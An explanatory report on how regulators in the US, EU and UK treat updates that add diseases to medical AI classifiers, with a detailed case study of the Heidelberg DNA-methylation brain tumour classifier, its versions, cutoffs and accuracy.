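Plans are optional and the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials said that adding a plan to a device already on the market requires a new application.

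The 2024 guidance illustrates the limits with invented devices, each of which has an authorised plan.

| Change | New application needed? |
|---|---|
| Skin lesion software runs on two more smartphones that meet the camera specifications in the plan | No |
| The same software analyses images from a thermal camera, which the plan doesn't mention | Yes |
| The manufacturer offers the skin software directly to patients | Yes |
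| Software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays also learns to detect a collapsed lung | Yes |
| The manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned, but uses a different standard for the correct answer | Yes |

The ventilator example matters for new diseases because definitions change. If a plan defined tinea by microscopy and the manufacturer later switched to a genetic test, the manufacturer would probably need to submit a new application.

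### Whether a plan can cover a new disease

The collapsed-lung example is the closest to adding a disease class. The new function was as accurate as the original and used the same images, but it still needed a new application. The FDA's stated reason is that the plan did not include the change, so the example does not show whether a plan could have included it.

By law, changes made under a plan must stay within the device's *intended use*, its general medical purpose. The FDA also believes they should generally stay within its *indications for use*, which describe the disease or condition the device diagnoses and the patients it is for. The FDA considers most changes to the indications too hard to judge in advance, although it may accept some, such as use with an additional device.

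If the skin classifier's indications name the diseases it can recognise, adding tinea changes the indications, and the manufacturer will probably need a new application. If the indications refer more broadly to common skin conditions, tinea might fit within them. Even then, the plan would have to name tinea and set out the data, tests and pass marks before the FDA authorised it. The manufacturer can ask the FDA for an opinion before applying. A plan can't cover a disease that nobody has described yet, because the manufacturer can't specify how to confirm cases or test the classifier on them.

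Plans are better suited to improving accuracy on listed diseases, adding cameras, or retraining for a group of patients with little earlier data. A planned improvement to the detector for unseen diseases might also qualify, since it would not add a diagnosis. Fibresolve's company used a plan to add information about the patient, but the program's only output was still whether the patient had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis.

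### How few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a study in *JAMA Health Forum*, counted these plans in FDA databases. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorised the first device with a plan in the third quarter of 2023.

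The researchers also found that manufacturers had disclosed a list of changes for 90% of the 43 plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Among the plans with a notification method, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions and 30% on direct correspondence. A hospital that doesn't reread the instructions could miss an update, so its contract should require direct notice.

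Dabek and colleagues see the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity and suggest that unidentified barriers remain. Uptake was probably low partly because many of these devices reached the market before the final guidance came out. The figures don't show how many manufacturers wanted a plan, or how many of the 43 plans would allow a new diagnosis.

### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies to a classifier for skin photographs, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) applies to software that analyses samples such as blood or tissue. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that diagnostic software under the MDR usually needs an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks devices. An update may count as a significant change and require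 another assessment. Adding a disease would very likely count, because it changes what the manufacturer claims the device can diagnose.

Under the EU's AI Act, a change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act, or if it alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified and documented beforehand can be exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) lists the duties that come with high-risk status, including recording model versions and monitoring the system after sale. A hospital that retrains a purchased classifier to recognise tinea could legally become its provider and take on these duties.

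The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and moved the date from which its high-risk requirements apply to AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, says that systems already on the market by the 2028 date must comply only if their design later changes substantially, and that the regulation does not define "substantial". Adding tinea in 2029 to a classifier on sale since 2025 could therefore bring the whole product under the new requirements. Some manufacturers may hurry to add diseases before the deadline, while others may avoid adding them afterwards.

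The device laws may change too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform that would add predetermined change control plans to the MDR. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported in late November 2026 that the full Parliament would vote in December. Until a reform becomes law, manufacturers must follow the current rules.

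Hospitals that build their own classifiers already have lighter duties under the MDR if no equivalent commercial device exists. The proposal would let them share such software with other hospitals in some circumstances and keep using it for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues warn that this could leave AI in routine use for long periods without a notified body's oversight. Without that oversight, the hospital's acceptance tests may be the only check on a new disease class.

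### The United Kingdom, and what must be reported

In Great Britain, manufacturers must tell their approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, about plans for substantial changes. In 2023 the national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), joined the FDA and Canada's regulator in publishing five principles for predetermined change control plans. One is transparency, which *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes as requiring detailed information for regulators and users about the parts of a device that may change. The principles do not create a legal route to pre-authorised updates. The government has been preparing new rules on approval before sale, so manufacturers should check the current position with the MHRA.

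Stricter British rules on monitoring after sale took effect in June 2025. In both Great Britain and the EU, the manufacturer is responsible for this monitoring and must report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers depend on hospitals to tell them about incidents. Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, hospitals in the EU will also have to monitor the system in use and inform the provider of serious incidents.

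It may be unclear whether a wrong label for an unlisted disease counts as an incident. The classifier has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because its developers never trained it to recognise the disease. But EU law also counts inadequate information from the manufacturer as an incident, and that could include a failure to warn that the classifier may label tinea as eczema. A hospital should report such a case and let the manufacturer and regulator decide. The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will track diagnostic errors that don't qualify as adverse events. Counting these errors for each missing disease would help a team decide which disease to add next.

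### Pre-authorised updates or a fresh review

Supporters of pre-authorised updates point out that the old version can keep harming patients while the new one waits for review. In the skin service, patients lose 336 days of full health a year to confusion between tinea and eczema. They would lose up to 168 days during a six-month review, or fewer if clinicians use skin scrapings in the meantime. Freyer and colleagues add that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to leave their models unchanged. A plan also sets the pass marks before the results are known, which makes a failure harder to excuse.

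A fresh review gives outsiders a chance to notice a disease that the pass marks left out. Suppose the service sees 50 patients a year with cutaneous lymphoma, and the update cuts the classifier's accuracy on them from 70% to 10%, as in the earlier example. That adds 30 wrong diagnoses a year. If patients lose more than about 11 days of full health to each one, the update does more harm than good, even if it prevents every error with tinea. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, makes a related argument in *Medizinprodukte*, warning that the EU member states' position on the reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members carry out such checks, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them.

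The case for fresh review is stronger when the update adds a new disease class. The manufacturer usually can't know in advance which listed diseases the new one will be confused with, and a plan would need that information to set the right limits. The risks of adding a new camera or more training cases of a listed disease are easier to predict, so a plan with a limit for each disease can offer similar protection with less delay.

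A manufacturer that wants to add a new disease to its classifier can shorten the review by agreeing on the tests with the regulator while still collecting cases. The FDA offers advice on testing before an application and intends to focus its review on the parts of a device that have changed most. The regulator would still see the results for tinea, lymphoma and the withheld diseases before the new version reached patients.

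## A complete example: the Heidelberg brain tumour classifier

The Heidelberg classifier's developers collected tumours that it could not classify, found new types among them, and retrained it to recognise those types. They released it in 2016 as a free research tool. Since 2022 the spin-off company Heidelberg Epignostix has offered it for diagnosis, according to BioRN's *AI-supported molecular cancer diagnosis for brain tumors* (2025).

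### What the classifier measures

The classifier uses DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical marks on a tumour's DNA. A tumour keeps much of the pattern of the cell it grew from and adds new changes, so two tumours that look identical under the microscope can have different patterns (Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues, 2025, *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*).

The laboratory array gives a value for each site on the DNA:

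share methylated = methylated signal / (methylated signal + unmethylated signal)

A value of 0.8 means that about 80% of the copies of that site in the sample carry the mark. The classifier uses the 10,000 sites that best separate the tumour types.

It combines them with a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular site is more than 60% methylated. Each answer leads to another question or to a tumour type. Every tree trains on a different random selection of samples, and only a few random sites are available for each question, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. A tumour type's raw score is the share of trees that predict it. If 6,200 of 10,000 trees predict medulloblastoma, its raw score is 0.62.

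### Version 11 and its "no match" result

Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, trained version 11 on 2,801 samples in 91 classes, 82 of tumours and nine of control tissue, such as normal cerebellum. The smallest classes had eight samples each, compared with the 100 cases that Google required for a skin condition. They trained each tree on the same number of samples from every class so that common tumours would not dominate.

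A raw score of 0.62 can be strong evidence for one class and weak evidence for another, because the trees' votes are more consistent for some tumours than for others. A second model therefore converts the votes into *calibrated scores*, which estimate the probability of each class. The 91 calibrated scores add up to 1, so version 11 is still a closed-set classifier. It abstains when no score reaches the threshold of 0.9, and the result is then "no match".

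Capper and colleagues chose the 0.9 cutoff by comparing reference samples that the classifier got right with those it got wrong. A cutoff of 0.84 gave the best balance between rejecting mistakes and keeping correct answers. At 0.96, the classifier rejected all its mistakes but also 17% of its correct answers. They settled on a value in between, partly because routine samples tend to score lower than carefully selected reference samples. Every sample in this analysis belonged to a listed class, so the cutoff protects mainly against confusion between listed tumours. The analysis did not measure how often the cutoff detects tumours from classes missing from the training data.

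The team then tested the classifier on 1,104 new tumours, many of them rare or difficult. It matched 977 (88%) to a class and returned "no match" for the other 127. Of the matches, 838 agreed with the pathologists' diagnosis and 139 did not. After further tests on the disagreements, the pathologists adopted the classifier's answer in 129 cases and kept their own in ten. Those ten are about 1% of the matches, but more of the matches may have been wrong, because the team re-examined only the cases where the two diagnoses differed. The tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is, also changed in 92 of the 129 revised cases.

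*Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Heidelberg's pathologists handle scores below the cutoff. If a sample contains plenty of tumour and scores between 0.5 and 0.84, they treat the result as a suggestion and look for other evidence, for example by sequencing a gene that is often altered in the suggested tumour type. They generally disregard scores below 0.5.

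### How unmatched samples became new tumour types

A "no match" can mean that the sample contained too little tumour. To see whether some of the 127 unmatched cases had something else in common, Capper and colleagues placed all the new tumours on a map with the reference samples. The mapping software puts tumours with similar methylation close together, without using their diagnoses. Many unmatched cases lay at the edges of known groups or away from them, often near other unmatched cases.

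Two of them, both from girls, lay side by side. Both tumours had many extra copies of the same short stretch of chromosome 6, which contains five genes, including PLAGL1. No other tumour in the study had this change. The pair were probably early examples of a type that *Amplification of the PLAG-family genes—PLAGL1 and PLAGL2—is a key feature* (2023) later named "CNS embryonal tumor with PLAGL amplification". Doctors had first diagnosed more than half of the tumours in the 2023 study as medulloblastoma, another embryonal tumour or a high-grade glioma.

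Two cases were too few for a class, but the developers could find more through a website. Hospitals could upload methylation data there, get a free classification, and agree to let the developers use the data. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site had analysed more than 160,000 profiles by October 2024. The developers regularly redrew the map, looked for new clusters, and checked each candidate against other evidence, including DNA and RNA sequencing, the tissue's appearance and the patients' medical histories.

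The large collection of website uploads helped the developers notice rare tumour types, but uploads make up only about 11% of the training set for the next version, 12.8. Another 19% came from version 11's reference samples, and the rest were mostly samples from collaborating institutions or diagnostic cases added to small classes.

Sill and colleagues also estimated that, at 1,236 new cases a month, finding ten more cases of a typical rare subclass would take an average of 2.9 years. Such a subclass accounts for about one case in 4,300. The number of new classes has levelled off, and they conclude that few clearly distinct types probably remain undiscovered. This is less certain for extremely rare tumours, since finding ten cases of a type ten times rarer would take 29 years. It is also less certain for patients in low- and middle-income countries, who are under-represented in the data.

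### One new type, from cluster to treatment

*Glioneuronal tumor with ATRX alteration, kinase fusion and anaplastic features (GTAKA)* (Bogumil, Sill and colleagues, 2023) describes 20 tumours that formed their own cluster on a map of more than 100,000. The patients were between 4 and 76 years old, and pathologists had given the tumours various diagnoses. The 20 tumours again formed a separate group on a second map, which compared them with 718 related ones.

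The strongest evidence that GTAKA was a real tumour type came from tests that did not use methylation. The team searched the 16 tumours with suitable material for gene fusions, in which parts of two genes join together. All 16 had a fusion involving a gene for a protein that passes growth signals into the cell, and in 11 that gene belonged to the NTRK family. The gene ATRX was also altered in all 16 tumours for which the team reports a result. A laboratory fault might create a false cluster on the map but would be very unlikely to produce the same genetic changes in samples from several countries.

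Version 12.8 includes GTAKA as a class, which can affect treatment because there are drugs that block NTRK proteins. *Dramatic response to entrectinib in a rare glioneuronal tumor* (2025) describes a patient whose tumour scored 0.89 for GTAKA and 0.90 for the broad group that contains it. Staining showed that the tumour cells had lost almost all their ATRX protein, as expected for GTAKA, and genetic analysis showed an NTRK2 fusion. The tumour responded dramatically to entrectinib, which blocks NTRK proteins.

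This is a single case, and doctors are more likely to publish a dramatic response than a failure. A broad test for gene fusions could have found the drug target without the classifier. The new class is most useful when a hospital doesn't test every tumour for fusions, because it gives doctors a specific reason to order the test.

GTAKA is not yet an established diagnosis everywhere. A review from September 2026, *Updates on diagnostic and prognostic molecular biomarkers of CNS tumors*, lists it as an emerging type. *A case report on the diagnosis and treatment of a glioneuronal tumor* (2026) notes that there are no standard treatment guidelines. The patient in that report had a brain tumour removed in 2003, which the pathology report described as a grade 2 astrocytoma. The doctors could not retrieve the original slides, so they could not check whether that tumour was already GTAKA.

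Progress on other new types varies. The World Health Organization (WHO) included one of them, diffuse glioneuronal tumour with oligodendroglioma-like features and nuclear clusters, in its 2021 classification. For the PLAGL tumours, *Comparative Clinical and Imaging‐Based Evaluation of Therapeutic Modalities in CNS Embryonal Tumours* (2025) reports that doctors can now identify the type precisely but have had no evidence on how to treat it. A correct label prevents doctors from assuming the tumour is an ordinary medulloblastoma, but it does not by itself provide a better treatment.

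### Version 12.8 and its four levels

Sill and colleagues trained version 12.8 on 7,495 samples in 184 subclasses. They grouped the subclasses into classes, the classes into families, and the families into superfamilies. The superfamilies mostly correspond to the WHO's broad categories, such as ependymal tumours. Many of the subclasses do not yet affect treatment.

A tumour can belong to only one subclass, so the classifier can add up the scores within a group:

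family score = sum of the scores of all subclasses in the family

For example, version 12.8 has nine subclasses of posterior fossa group A ependymoma, a tumour at the back of the brain. Suppose a child's tumour scores 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 for three of them. None of these scores is high enough to name the subclass, but they add up to 0.95 for the broader group. The pathologist can report the broader group and leave the subclass open. Version 11 added scores this way for eight families, and version 12.8 does so for the whole list.

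The hierarchy helps when the tumour's type is in the training data but the classifier can't distinguish it from closely related types. It can mislead when the type is missing, because moderate scores for several similar tumours can add up to a confident match to their family.

Each class also has a grade for the evidence that it is a distinct tumour type. An international group of neuropathologists reviewed the grades.

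| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Identical to a type or subtype in the 2021 WHO classification | WNT-activated medulloblastoma |
| b | One large study or several smaller ones, or a distinct part of a WHO type | Eight subclasses of group 3 and 4 medulloblastoma |
| c | One small study or case series | GTAKA |
| d | Only a cluster on the methylation map | Two groups of childhood high-grade glioma |

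A tumour that scores 0.95 for a grade d class closely matches a known cluster, but that cluster may turn out to be part of another disease. Doctors would therefore need other evidence before changing a patient's treatment.

Class definitions will keep changing. *PLAG1 fusions define a third subtype of CNS embryonal tumor* (2025), for instance, adds a subtype to the PLAGL group. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* (2026) therefore recommends that every report state the classifier version. If a hospital reanalyses an old sample and gets a new label, the reason may be a change in the classification rather than in the tumour.

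### Accuracy, calibration and the cutoff

Sill and colleagues measured accuracy by *cross-validation*. They divided the reference samples into five parts, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every sample. The classifier assigned 95% of samples to the right subclass, and most of its errors were between closely related subclasses.

Sill and colleagues also report a *Brier score* of 0.028. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers, where the correct class counts as 1 and every other class as 0. If a tumour gets 0.9 for its true class, the squared difference for that class is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and if it gets only 0.1, the squared difference is 0.81. A perfect classifier scores 0, and confident mistakes raise the score most. Sill and colleagues describe the calibration as exceptionally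 good, and 0.028 is a low score. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

Both results apply only to samples from listed classes. The 95% also partly measures consistency, because the developers used methylation to define many of the classes. For some of these classes, no other test can provide an independent diagnosis. Capper and colleagues gave this problem as their reason for using cross-validation instead of a separate test set for version 11.

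Version 12.8 keeps the 0.9 cutoff and applies it at family level. When the developers calculated the best cutoff for each subclass separately, the highest was 0.77, so 0.9 is cautious for most of them. The international group cIMPACT-NOW advises pathologists to treat scores as a continuum, according to a summary by Al Sharie and colleagues. A family score of 0.88 may still support a diagnosis if microscopy and genetic tests agree with it.

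### Whether version 12.8 places more tumours than version 11

In the developers' database, version 12.8 gave 97,213 samples a subclass score of at least 0.7. Version 11 also reached 0.7 for 79,749 (82%) of these samples. Some of the other 17,464 belonged to newly added types, but at least 4,137 of the 17,464 (about 24%) were glioblastomas or astrocytomas of types that version 11 already listed, so the larger training set seems to have helped with existing types too.

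This comparison favours version 12.8, because the developers selected the samples by its score. Suppose two equally good versions each place 800 of 1,000 samples, and 700 of these are the same. If only the 800 that the new version placed are counted, the new version places 100% and the old one 87.5%. Selecting by the old version's score would give the old version the same advantage. The 97,213 samples also include the ones used to train version 12.8, and a random forest usually gives its own training samples high scores.

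A fairer test would run both versions on every new sample from a fixed period, count the tumours that only one of them placed, and check whether the labels were correct. The 82% includes every tumour that version 11 scored at 0.7 or more, even any it mislabelled because the true type was not on its list. The developers now know which samples belong to the new types, so they could count how often version 11 made this confident error.

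Sill and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result. Several of them co-founded the company that sells the classifier, and some now work there.

### Results from other hospitals

Other hospitals have published match rates for both versions. Euzébio, Silva and colleagues tested version 12.8 on tumours from 182 children at a cancer centre in Brazil (*Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool*, 2025). The table compares their result with those from the earlier studies in Germany, Sweden and Qatar.

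| Study | Version | Cutoff | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler and colleagues, 1,481 tumours | 11 | 0.84 for a class | 82% |
| Schepke and colleagues, 240 children | 11 | 0.84 for a class | 78% |
| Euzébio and colleagues, 163 children | 12.8 | 0.9 for a family | 83% |
| Moosa and colleagues, 75 children | 12.8 | 0.9 for a superfamily | 79% |
| Moosa and colleagues, the same children | 12.8 | 0.9 for a subclass | 59% |

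We can't tell from these rates which version is better, because the patients, cutoffs and levels differ. But they suggest that a hospital should expect "no match" for roughly one tumour in five, even with the longer list. The subclass result from Qatar is also far below the 95% accuracy from cross-validation, but the two figures measure different things, because the right subclass can score highest and still miss the cutoff, especially if the sample is poor.

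The Brazilian rate leaves out 19 samples that the classifier labelled as normal or other control tissue. Including them lowers it to 74%. No pathologist had checked the frozen pieces that the laboratory used, and Euzébio and colleagues attribute the 19 results to a fault in how the samples were supplied. The control classes were useful because without them the classifier would have had only tumour labels to assign. Most of the remaining samples with high scores contained more than 70% tumour cells.

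The classifier changed the diagnosis for 28 of the 134 Brazilian children in the final analysis (21%). At five outside centres that had used version 11, the figure was 12% overall and ranged from 6% to 25%. The high rate in Brazil probably reflects the hospital's limited access to other molecular tests. The new diagnoses were not necessarily correct, though, and the children had already been treated based on the original ones. The study therefore can't show whether the new diagnoses would have improved their care.

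A German study of more than 1,200 children with newly diagnosed brain tumours provides some evidence on outcomes. Pathologists had classified 96 of the tumours as high-grade gliomas, and version 12.8 confidently assigned 22% of these to a lower-grade type. Sill and colleagues report that children whose diagnosis changed in this way did better over a median of two and a half years. This suggests that some could have had less intensive treatment, although the study did not test that.

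### What image classifiers can copy

A skin service could copy much of this process. It could keep every flagged photograph with its final diagnosis, look for clusters every few months, and retrain on the old and new cases together. It could also add up the shares of related diseases and grade each new class by the strength of its evidence.

Sharing data centrally would be harder for skin photographs than for methylation data. Methylation arrays measure largely the same sites in every hospital, and the free analysis gave hospitals a reason to upload their results. Skin photographs can identify the patient, and hospitals store them in different ways. Privacy also limits the sharing of methylation data, and researchers need an agreement to get the raw reference data for version 12.8. The developers of an image classifier could offer free analysis in return for uploads, but they would need patients'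 permission and a way to collect the final diagnoses.

Methylation measurements are also more stable than photographs. When two laboratories separately processed 53 tumours for Capper and colleagues, 51 got the same result at both, and the other two scored slightly below 0.9 at one of them. A rash can look different in another light or through another camera, so equipment is more likely to cause a cluster among photographs than among methylation profiles. But methylation results can still vary with the array. Sill and colleagues report that every new array version has required substantial work to keep the classifier compatible, and the infant cerebellum samples scored differently on two versions.

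The most important difference is who reads the result. A brain tumour patient has usually had surgery or a biopsy, and a pathologist compares the classifier's answer with the tissue and often with genetic tests. The same array also shows which parts of the chromosomes the tumour has gained or lost. The classifier doesn't use this information, so it gives the pathologist a further check at no extra cost. A family doctor with a photograph of a rash may have no similar evidence to check the answer against before prescribing a cream. An image classifier used this way needs to be routinely followed by a confirmatory test, such as a skin scraping.
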